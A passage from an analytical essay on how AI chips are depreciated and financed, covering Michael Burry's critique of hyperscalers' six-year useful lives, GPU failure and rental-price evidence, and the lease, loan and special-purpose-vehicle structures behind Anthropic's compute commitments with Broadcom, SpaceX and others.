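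The fleet example supports his point about future spending. Replacing $140 billion of servers every six years costs an average of $23.3 billion a year at unchanged prices. A company that has just extended the estimated life of its servers from four years to six reports depreciation of $18.7 billion on them, so an investor who used that figure to estimate annual replacement costs would underestimate them by about a fifth.

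The example gives less support to Cooper's claim that the rules matter more than the estimates. Extending the useful life from four years to six lowers the fourth year's depreciation by $16.3 billion. Of this, $11.7 billion comes from the longer life and $4.7 billion from the rule against revising past charges. Depreciating parts separately could have a larger effect, but a company would still have to estimate how long the accelerators last. Cooper's claim therefore holds only if the chosen lives are roughly right, which his critics dispute.

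## The dispute over how long an AI chip is useful

Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short* for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, is the best-known critic of the hyperscalers' estimates. In November 2025 he wrote on X that these companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that this would inflate profit by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. In a post quoted by the Albany Advertiser, he called the lengthening of useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet reply that old chips are still heavily used.

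### What Burry's figure assumes

Burry argued that because Nvidia brings out new products every two to three years, a company that buys huge numbers of Nvidia chips has no reason to lengthen the useful life of its computing equipment. He later assumed a useful life of 2.5 years and projected that the companies would overstate their assets by $226 billion through 2028, according to Finviz's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting*.

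In a simple model, Burry's figure of $176 billion requires spending of only $176 billion a year, starting in 2026, on servers that last three years but are depreciated over six. The owners charge a sixth of the price each year instead of a third, so they understate depreciation by a sixth of the price in each of the first three years. The error applies to one year's purchases in 2026, two years' in 2027 and three years' in 2028. The total is six sixths, or one year's purchases.

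The companies are spending much more than that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the 2026 capital expenditure plans of the four largest buyers at about $670 billion. If two-thirds of that went on short-lived equipment, as at Microsoft in the quarter described earlier, they would buy about $447 billion of such equipment a year. They would then understate depreciation by $176 billion even if the equipment actually lasted about 4.3 years. Burry's dollar figure could therefore be right even if he is wrong about the three-year life. The model leaves out equipment bought before 2026, some of which would lower the total, and it treats ordinary servers like AI servers.

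Burry's argument is weak where it infers how long owners will use their chips from Nvidia's release schedule, because owners can keep using old chips after new ones come out. His estimate holds only if owners stop using chips well before six years, or sell them for very little. Even then, the owners' mistaken estimate would not be fraud if managers had made it honestly.

### The replies

Nvidia's chief financial officer has said that the A100, a chip launched in 2020, still runs at full utilization. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said the same in October 2025 about seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, according to Zeoli. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, as Rajgopal reports.

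The research firm Alpine Macro made a more detailed case that old chips stay useful, in a note described by Fortune (2025). Software written for new chips often speeds up old ones too, and the A100 now runs two to three times as fast as it did initially. Demand for inference is also growing faster than demand for training. Inference often doesn't need the latest hardware, so a company can use a larger number of old chips instead.

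Owners can also move a chip to easier work as it ages, from training to inference and then to internal tasks. theCUBE Research estimates, in an analysis on SiliconANGLE, that this makes a chip's life two to three times as long. Microsoft's Fabric data service already uses older GPUs to speed up database queries, without customers having to change how they run their databases (Branscombe, 2026, *Old GPUs don't excite AI researchers*).

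These replies answer Burry's argument from the release schedule well, because a chip that is no longer good enough to train a leading model can still do paid work. They are less convincing about how much that work pays. Better software also speeds up new chips, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between old and new, and a chip can be fully used even when it rents for very little. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the company's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100.

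### Four meanings of a chip's life

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for four different periods.

| Meaning | When it ends | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical life | The chip breaks for good | Replacement rates in large clusters |
| Earning life | Running the chip costs more than it brings in | Rents, and the cost of power and space |
| Planned life | The owner intends to replace the chip | Retirement dates and company plans |
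| Accounting life | The owner finishes depreciating the chip | Annual reports |

The accounting life is supposed to match the planned life. Physical life and earning life limit how long an owner can sensibly plan to keep a chip, but the planned life can be much shorter than either. An owner with plenty of power and space will run an old chip for as long as it covers its running cost, but an owner short of power may replace a working, profitable chip with a newer one that would earn more.

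### How often chips break

Many people who think chips wear out quickly cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. The run used 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, including 148 times because of faulty GPUs and 72 because of faults in the chips' memory. Those 220 faults equal about nine a year for every hundred chips, which critics repeat as a 9% failure rate. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, not replacements, and that a restart clears most memory errors.

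*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many GPUs were replaced in Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. At those rates, a company would lose about 2% of its A100s and 5% of its H100s over six years, compared with 43% at a rate of 9% a year.

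Two replacements are too few to give a precise rate for the H100. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than they would be at a busy AI lab, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

Zeoli also cites Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He writes that only 0.4% of its 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, had a double-bit error in five and a half years. A double-bit error is a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports the same percentage, with such errors on 112 chips, but its data covers less than two and a half years, from January 2020 to May 2022. The number of errors didn't rise in that time, which suggests the chips weren't wearing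 out, though chips with heavier long-term use were more likely to have them. The study is weaker evidence on physical life than Delta's records because a chip can fail in other ways.

An earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer, Titan, had a much worse record. Its 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to the documentation for *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. The model's depreciation rate of 30% a year is based on this result. Replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, so Titan's record may reflect a problem with the original batch. It still shows that owners can't assume a new chip design will physically last a long time.

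Little evidence supports the claim that GPUs last only one to three years under heavy use. Zeoli traces it to a 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Tom's Hardware, which reported the quote, could not verify the person's name.

Failures cost money even when few chips need replacing, because large jobs need spares. Cui and colleagues estimate that an operator would need 5% extra capacity to keep a large job available 99.9% of the time. At Prometheus, a Meta cluster in Ohio, more than 11% of the accelerators had failed or were idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). That figure includes spares, so it isn't a failure rate, but it means that the average chip in the cluster does less work than a calculation based only on active chips would suggest.

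### When cloud companies retired older chips

Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025 after eight years, and both clouds had dropped the older K80 after about seven years. Zeoli notes that none of these chips was retired because it had stopped working. Nvidia ended CUDA software support for the V100's generation in August 2025, eight years after launch.

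These dates are weaker evidence for a six-year life than they seem, because they overstate how long a typical chip was in use. The lifespans they imply are counted from the chip's launch, but a cloud company keeps buying a model for years afterward. A V100 that Microsoft installed three years after launch would have served for five years, not eight. The dates also mark when a company retired its last machines, and it may have removed most of the others long before. Owners retire some equipment before the end of its estimated life, as Amazon did in 2024.

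### What old chips earn

Rents are better evidence of whether a chip is still worth running. Zeoli gives these prices for an hour's use of an H100:

| Date | Price per hour | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Not specified |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

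Spot prices are for short-notice rentals and aren't directly comparable with contract prices. At either price, H100s that companies bought in the second half of 2023 are now about three years old and rent for several times their running cost, which Zeoli puts at $0.40 an hour for power and space. They are clearly earning money for longer than the 2.5 years in Burry's later estimate.

Amazon's cloud launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. If rents kept falling at that rate, they would cover a running cost of $0.40 an hour for another five to seven years. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029. CoreWeave owned few servers before 2023, so many of the chips under that contract may be much newer than the A100 design.

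Resale prices would be a more direct measure of what an old chip is worth, because they reflect what buyers expect it to earn over its remaining life. But Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts.

### How a shortage supports old chips

New chips reduce what customers will pay for old ones. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does about 3.2 times as many calculations per second as an A100 and reads its memory about 1.6 times as fast. It draws 700 watts against the A100's 400, so it does about 1.8 times as many calculations per watt.

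If H100s are freely available, a customer whose work is limited by calculation speed should pay at most about 31% of the H100's rent for an A100. For work limited by memory speed, which includes much inference, the maximum is about 63%. The next table gives both maximum A100 rents at three different H100 rents.

| H100 rent per hour | A100, work limited by calculation | A100, work limited by memory |
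|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $0.73 | $1.47 |
| $1.70 | $0.53 | $1.06 |
| $1.00 | $0.31 | $0.63 |

The A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58, far more than its calculation speed alone would justify. Customers may be using it for work limited by memory, or they may be paying extra because they can't get an H100. A shortage raises the A100's rent in both cases, since it makes H100s more expensive and leaves some customers with no alternative. Chips were very scarce in early 2026. H100 contract prices rose 38% in five months, capacity for immediate use sold out, and CoreWeave reported that A100 prices were rising too.

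When supply catches up, both effects reverse. If H100 rents returned to their October 2025 low of $1.70, the A100 could still cover its $0.40 running cost on either kind of work. If they fell to $1.00, it could do so only on memory-limited work. The A100 could stay worth running through another slump like the last one, but perhaps not through a deeper one. Rents during a shortage are a poor guide for a company that buys chips in 2026 and needs to know what they will earn in 2031.

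A shortage of power, by contrast, encourages owners to replace old chips early. A kilowatt's worth of A100s earns $3.25 an hour if each chip rents for $1.30, the middle of the current range. H100s drawing the same power earn $3.36 at the contract price, so an owner would gain almost nothing by replacing A100s with them. Nvidia's newer B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so to justify replacing A100s it would have to rent for enough above $3.25 an hour to repay its purchase price. These figures count only the power that the chips themselves draw.

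### Does "still running" mean six years is right?

Old chips still in full use show that an AI chip can stay useful for more than three years, but not that a company's average chip will last six, because the chips still running are the ones their owners chose to keep. Suppose a company bought 100 chips seven years ago, retired 60 of them after four years and still runs the other 40. It can truthfully say that its seven-year-old chips are in full use, although the average chip in the batch has so far served only 5.2 years.

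How long earlier chips stayed useful may also be a poor guide to how long newer ones will. Nvidia now plans a new AI chip every year, and its newest chips use more power and need different cooling. Companies installed most of their AI chips too recently to know how long they will keep them. Zeoli estimates that if a fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of its chips are no more than two years old.

The evidence up to late 2026 suggests a useful life much closer to the companies' estimate of five to six years than to Burry's two to three, at least for the A100 and H100. It isn't precise enough to distinguish between five years and six.

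### Why equal yearly charges can be too low at first

Unlike Burry, Zeoli accepts a six-year life. His main criticism of the hyperscalers is that they charge the same depreciation every year, even though a chip earns most when it is new. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It runs 70% of the time at market rents, costs $0.40 an hour to operate and earns about $101,000 over six years. For the last three years, he assumes a rent of $2.35 an hour.

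The table compares straight-line and sum-of-the-years'-digits depreciation, in thousands of dollars. The second method adds the numbers from one to six to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on.

| Year | Cash earned | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 6.7 | 25.8 | 11.4 | 21.1 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
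| 3 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

Half of the cash arrives in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges only a third of the cost to those years. If the owner spread the $40,000 in proportion to the cash, the first year's charge would be about $12,900, nearly twice the straight-line amount. Straight-line depreciation therefore overstates the first year's profit even though the chip lasts six years.

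Zeoli argues that the sum-of-digits method follows the cash closely. It does better in the first year, but by his own figures it overcorrects later. The depreciation charge is 54% of the cash in the second year and 16% in the sixth, so reported profit rises at the end of the chip's life while the cash it earns stays flat.

Straight-line depreciation is more accurate for a whole fleet than for a single chip, because the errors on chips of different ages largely cancel out. In Zeoli's model, it equals 40% of the cash earned by a fleet of constant size, but only 31% if the fleet grows by 50% a year, because more of the chips are in their first years, when they earn the most. The sum-of-digits charge is 40% to 41% either way. So under straight-line depreciation, a fast-growing owner reports a margin about nine percentage points higher than it would with a steady fleet, and the difference disappears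 when growth stops.

The model assumes that every batch of chips earns money in the same pattern as the 2023 batch, which went into service during an extreme shortage. If those chips had earned only as much in their first year as in their second, the nine-point effect would roughly halve. For chips that went into service in October 2025, rents instead rose over the next few months. Zeoli is probably right that income usually falls as a chip ages, but the size of the distortion depends on when the company bought its chips.

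Chip owners could also base depreciation on resale prices, as car rental companies do, and revise it every quarter. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when the resale value of its electric cars fell. Lenders already allow for chips earning more of their income early, since they usually want loans secured on chips repaid within three to five years.

### Rajgopal's reconstruction of Meta's fleet

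An outsider can't check a company's estimate without knowing how old its chips are and how many it has retired. In November 2026 Rajgopal tried to work this out for Meta by reconstructing its fleet of AI chips from public data, and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals had, and because it didn't rent computing to others, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

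He concludes that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays off. He separates three questions that the public debate mixes together. The first is whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years. The second is how much it must spend just to keep its competitive position, which can be more than its depreciation if rivals have newer and cheaper computing. The third is whether the chips earn more than investors could have made elsewhere with the same money. A company could choose the right useful life for its chips and still have made a bad investment.

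The rent or resale price of an old chip is evidence of its useful life, but Meta uses many chips to rank advertisements, and these could be worth far more to Meta than any buyer would pay. The cost of buying the same computing power today shows how far a chip has fallen behind newer ones. That cost can drop sharply while the old chip keeps running, so Burry and his critics can both cite real evidence.

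Public chip counts limit any reconstruction of this kind. According to Converge Digest, a Meta researcher put the company's fleet at more than 600,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that combines chips of different generations into one number. Measured by calculation speed, 600,000 H100-equivalents could be 600,000 H100s or 1.9 million A100s, and those two fleets would have very different ages and remaining lives.

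Rajgopal therefore wants Meta to publish a fleet table that investors can audit. To test Meta's estimate of useful life, the table would need to show how many chips of each generation the company bought each year, what they cost and how many are still in use. If it showed that Meta had bought 50,000 chips in 2022 and had only 10,000 of them left at the end of 2026, investors would know that most of that batch had lasted less than the five and a half years Meta assumes in its accounts. Adding the work each generation does would help investors judge returns, though Meta might object that this would also inform its competitors.

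Meta is also becoming harder to study. Its shares rose 9% in July 2026 on a report that it planned to sell AI infrastructure services (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*). Such a business would remove one of Rajgopal's reasons for choosing the company. Meta also gets most of its new capacity by leasing data centers and renting cloud computing, according to SemiAnalysis, so a table of the chips it owns would leave out the ones it rents.

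## Renting, leasing and borrowing to obtain chips

Labs can buy chips, lease them under an operating or finance lease, or pay for computing power as a cloud service. The choice can change a lab's reported operating profit and debt by billions of dollars, even if it pays the same amount of cash. A lab that has committed to renting a chip for five years has to keep paying even if a much better one comes out after two, so the lab can bear the loss from obsolescence instead of the chip's owner.

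Whether a lab is leasing chips or buying a service depends on who controls the machines. Under US rules, the contract is a lease if the lab directs the use of particular machines and gets nearly all of their output, and the supplier has no practical right to replace them. If a cloud company can run the lab's work on any of its machines and swap them as it likes, the lab is buying a service.

### One cluster, four sets of accounts

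Suppose a lab needs a cluster of accelerators for five years and agrees to pay $10 billion at the end of each year. It can borrow at 8%, so a payment due in one year is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.08 today, and later payments are worth less. In billions of dollars, the five payments are worth:

10/1.08 + 10/1.08² + 10/1.08³ + 10/1.08⁴ + 10/1.08⁵ = 39.9

The lab charges $10 billion a year against operating profit whether the contract is a service or an operating lease. It records no debt for future payments under a service contract, but an operating lease requires it to record an asset and a lease liability of $39.9 billion.

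Under a finance lease, the lab records the same asset and liability but splits the yearly cost into amortization and interest. It amortizes the asset over five years, at $8.0 billion a year, and records 8% interest on what it still owes, which is $3.2 billion in the first year. Only the amortization reduces operating profit.

The next table shows first-year figures, in billions of dollars, for a cluster that brings in $15 billion of revenue. In this example, the lab has no other costs and pays no tax. A lab that buys the cluster pays $39.9 billion from its own cash and expects the chips to be worthless after five years.

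| | Cloud service | Operating lease | Finance lease | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Operating profit | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Profit after interest | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Change in cash | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 | −24.9 |
| Liability at the start | 0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 0 |

Compared with a cloud service, the finance lease raises operating profit by $2 billion and EBITDA by $10 billion, though the lab pays its supplier the same amount on the same day. Profit after interest is $1.2 billion lower in the first year, because the lab owes the most then and so its interest is highest. The lease's total charge, depreciation plus interest, falls from $11.2 billion in the first year to $8.7 billion in the fifth. Over the five years, the total is $50 billion under each of the three rental contracts.

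A finance lease also improves reported cash flow from operations. The lab's first payment consists of $3.2 billion of interest and $6.8 billion of debt repayment, and US rules classify the repayment as a financing activity. A lab that defines free cash flow as cash from operations minus equipment purchases would leave out that $6.8 billion. Meta avoids this by also deducting its finance lease repayments.

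Labs that report under IFRS have less room for such differences, because IFRS treats nearly all leases much as US rules treat finance leases.

### How Anthropic's new leases count

Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It now leases equipment directly, and its commitments include $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on its TPUs. Strauss and O'Reilly write that Anthropic treats these leases more like investments in equipment, which is consistent with finance lease accounting.

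Under US rules, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions. One of the two that matter most here is that the lease covers most of the equipment's remaining economic life, which companies usually take to mean at least 75%. A five-year lease covers 83% of a six-year life but only 63% of an eight-year life, and Alphabet says it still runs eight-year-old TPUs.

The second condition is that the present value of the payments is nearly all of the equipment's price, usually at least 90%. An earlier deal suggests that Anthropic's leases meet it. AI XPV Platform is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The owners put in only about $800 million of their own money, according to press reports cited in Cape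 Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. The rent therefore repays nearly the whole price with interest, which makes its present value close to that price, so the leases would most likely be classified as finance leases.

If all $161 billion of leases ran at once on the terms in the example, they would raise Anthropic's operating profit by about $6.5 billion a year compared with cloud services at the same price. Its best quarterly operating profit so far was about $1 billion. But first-year interest would be $10.3 billion, so profit before tax would be $3.8 billion lower that year. Anthropic's "compute efficiency", revenue divided by computing expense, would also rise unless the company counted the interest as a computing cost. For the cluster in the example, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 1.9.

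Little of this affects the 2026 results. A company records a leased asset and its liability only when it can start using the equipment, and Anthropic (2026) expects the new TPU capacity to start coming online in 2027. Investors comparing 2028 with 2026 will therefore need to separate real improvement in Anthropic's operating margin from the effect of the change in contract type.

Forlini puts the Broadcom lease payments at $125.2 billion, excluding interest, while another published figure is $161 billion. If the larger figure covers the same equipment with interest included, five equal yearly payments would imply an interest rate of about 9%. But the $36 billion difference is also close to the size of the AI XPV deal, so the larger figure may cover both the Broadcom leases and that deal.

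### Broadcom's loan and the $63 billion financing

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay the rent. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for its leased equipment. Anthropic can cover the fee by issuing Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, but it cannot draw the money as cash.

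The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If it covered $1 billion of rent with a 9% note and left the note outstanding for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion.

A note delays payment but doesn't make the chips cheaper. Anthropic would still charge the full amortization against operating profit, and it would also incur interest on the note. Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into Anthropic shares. If it did, Anthropic would never pay the rent in cash, and its other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

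Broadcom's loan to Anthropic could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion chip lease, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. Certain defaults would make much of the remaining rent due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. Anthropic could therefore lose access to the credit when it is short of cash.

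Broadcom gains sales by lending to Anthropic, which is likely to be its largest computing customer in 2027. An analyst at Seaport Research told Reuters that Broadcom was following Nvidia, which has used its strong finances to support chip sales. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "potential conflicts of interest", because one company supplies its hardware, influences the price and finances the purchase.

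In the $63 billion financing announced on October 26, Dina reports, Blackstone and three large banks will fund a new company to buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. The $42 billion loan, by contrast, pays rent. Both could relate to some of the same equipment, so adding them together may count part of its cost twice.

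### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Nolan reports that Anthropic's November filing disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Other published totals are lower because they come from the October filing or include only some of the contracts.

| Amount, $ billions | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 265.6 | Fixed or minimum purchases, as of June 30, 2026 | Global Data Center Hub |
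| 321.4 | Leases signed by June 30 that had not started | Global Data Center Hub |
| About 245 | Minimum obligations added after June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| 125–150 | Estimated TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, outside the filing's table of commitments | Global Data Center Hub |
| 542–567 | Computing and infrastructure, including the TPU estimate | Forlini |
| 630 | Seven infrastructure service and equipment contracts | Tully |
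| About 895 | Total future spending commitments in the November filing | Nolan |

The first three amounts come to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so the sum isn't a reliable total.

The $895 billion is about 13 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic doesn't owe it all soon, because the purchase commitments alone run for one to 20 years. Most of it will reduce profit only as Anthropic receives the capacity. The company held $122 billion of cash and short-term investments at the time of the October filing, so it will have to pay most of the $895 billion from future revenue or new funding.

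Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion of contracts. Anthropic usually orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that must start paying for its planes when they arrive, whether or not it can fill the seats.

The longest commitments are for power and buildings. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no limit on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on. If demand for AI had fallen by the end of a five-year chip lease, Anthropic could return the chips but would still owe 15 years of payments on a 20-year power contract.

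### SpaceX as a chip owner

SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that it rents to Anthropic and also owns xAI, a competing lab. Tully contrasts SpaceX's fast-growing capital expenditure with Anthropic's, which is still small.

Comparing the two companies' EBITDA would be misleading. When xAI trains a model on chips that SpaceX owns, most of the cost is depreciation, which EBITDA leaves out. When Anthropic rents the same kind of chip as a cloud service to train a model, EBITDA includes the whole rental cost. Comparing operating profit is fairer, though that measure still leaves out interest on any money SpaceX borrowed.

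A contract's headline value can far exceed what the customer is obliged to pay. Under one of its contracts with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. But either company can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any time.

The notice period leaves SpaceX with most of the risk that its chips become outdated. If Anthropic found something better, it could leave with three months' notice, and SpaceX would have to find another customer or use the chips itself. In return, Anthropic accepts the risk that SpaceX, a competitor, could withdraw the capacity just as quickly.

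### Tax deductions on a separate timetable

Owning chips also affects a company's tax bill. Congress passed a law in July 2025 that lets US companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they put it into service. At the federal rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys a $60,000 server saves $12,600 of tax in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction over six years, it would save $2,100 a year. The total is the same, but at 8% interest the immediate saving is worth about $2,000 more.

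In its published accounts, the company still depreciates the server by $10,000 a year. It records the postponed tax as a liability, so the faster deduction increases its cash but barely changes its reported profit.

Tax deductions for research can also come later than the expense in a company's accounts. For tax years from 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread the cost of US research over five years, starting halfway through the first year. A lab that spent $1 billion on US research in 2024 could deduct only $100 million that year, even if it expensed the full amount in its accounts. The 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for US research, but companies must still spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years.

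Deductions save cash only for a company with taxable income. A lab with a tax loss can carry it forward, but it can offset no more than 80% of the lab's taxable income in a later year. Immediate deductions are therefore worth more to a profitable hyperscaler than to a young lab.

Taxes can give a lab a reason to lease. If a contract counts as a true lease for tax, the owner deducts the cost of the chips and the lab deducts its rent. An owner with large profits can use the deduction at once and pass some of the benefit on to the lab through a lower rent. Tax law has its own definition of a lease, so a contract can be a finance lease in the lab's accounts but an ordinary rental on its tax return.

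### From chip life to the rental price

An owner has to recover the price of a chip from the hours it can sell:

cost per hour = price ÷ (8,760 hours a year × share of time in use × years of use)

A $40,000 chip that customers use 80% of the time costs its owner $0.95 per hour of use when the price is spread over six years, and $1.90 when it is spread over three. The next table also shows the hourly rent the owner must charge to earn 8% a year on its money, assuming the chip is worth nothing at the end.

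| Years of use | Chip cost per hour | Chip cost per hour with an 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.90 | $2.21 |
| 4 | $1.43 | $1.72 |
| 5 | $1.14 | $1.43 |
| 6 | $0.95 | $1.23 |

Zeoli's running cost of $0.40 an hour adds $0.50 to the cost of each hour sold, because the owner also pays for power and space during the hours it doesn't sell. At the $2.35 an hour that H100s rented for on one-year contracts in March 2026, an owner would need three to four years to earn its 8%.

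These figures depend on how long the chip earns money, not on the useful life in the owner's accounts. How quickly chips actually age affects rents mostly through supply. If companies expect new chips to earn money for only three years, they will buy fewer until rents rise enough to cover the cost.

An owner that already has the chips has a weaker bargaining position. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a range within which the price settles when a chip's first rental contract ends. The owner will accept anything above the cost of keeping the machine running, since an idle rack earns nothing. A customer able to build its own data center will pay no more than it would cost to produce the same computing itself, plus the value of the time and risk that renting saves.

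The upper limit matters at CoreWeave, where Microsoft provided about 67% of revenue in 2025 and is also a competitor. CoreWeave's largest customer, which it didn't name, accounted for only 36% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

The rent on a five-year lease also depends on what the owner expects the chip to be worth afterward. If the owner must recover the whole $40,000 within the lease at 8%, it must charge $1.43 an hour. If it expects to sell the chip for $8,000 after the lease, it can charge $1.23. The lab then pays 14% less, and the owner takes the risk that the chip will sell for less than $8,000.

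### Loans secured on chips

Many chip owners borrow to buy their chips. CoreWeave's lenders assume that its servers lose value evenly over six years and are worth nothing at the end, which matches CoreWeave's own accounting. The match doesn't prove that lenders trust the six-year estimate, because the amount CoreWeave can borrow depends on its signed customer contracts. CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which all rent out accelerators, have loan agreements that bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

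Lenders protect themselves further by asking for repayment well before the sixth year. Suppose a neocloud borrows $30,000 toward a $40,000 chip. Two years later, its customer has gone bankrupt and newer chips have cut the chip's resale price to $15,000, although its book value is still $26,700.

If the neocloud had agreed to repay the loan in equal parts over five years, it would still owe $18,000, and the lender could lose $3,000. With a three-year loan, it would owe $10,000, and the sale would cover the debt. The shorter loan protects the lender, but the neocloud must repay $10,000 a year instead of $6,000, so it needs higher rents or more cash of its own.

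### A separate company for the chips

AI XPV is a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one set of transactions. It owns the chips and owes the debt. Anthropic records only its own lease unless it both controls the activities that most affect AI XPV's results and takes a significant share of AI XPV's losses or gains. In that case, US accounting rules would require Anthropic to put AI XPV's assets and debt on its own balance sheet.

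AI XPV's debt has three parts. The $6 billion A1 notes pay one percentage point more than US government bonds, the $24 billion A2 notes pay 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion B notes pay 8.5%. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 investors first, and Broadcom covers their remaining loss up to $29 billion.

The next table shows who would lose if Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion still outstanding and Broadcom arranged a sale. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

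| Sale price of the chips | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose | Owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The actual exposure will probably stay below these amounts, because AI XPV borrows in about 16 stages as the chips arrive and Anthropic's rent reduces the debt. But none of the companies' filings gives a resale value for the chips, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, so investors can't tell which row of the table is most realistic.

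A default is also likely to coincide with a low resale price. Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying during a slump in demand for AI, when few other companies would want its chips. Broadcom would be especially exposed, because the same slump would reduce its chip sales.

If the chips become outdated early but Anthropic keeps paying, the lenders lose nothing. Anthropic bears the cost, because it must pay the agreed rent for five years while competitors use cheaper computing. After the lease ends, AI XPV's owners bear the risk, because they have to rent the chips out again or sell them.

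### Does finance limit Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies have since raised for the project. It concluded that finance is unlikely to be the main limit on how fast leading labs' computing grows in the near term.

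About $15.2 billion of this debt pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Developers build them and rent them to Fluidstack, a data center operator that supplies Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. For one of them, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests investors still see risks there, including construction delays and limits on Google's support.

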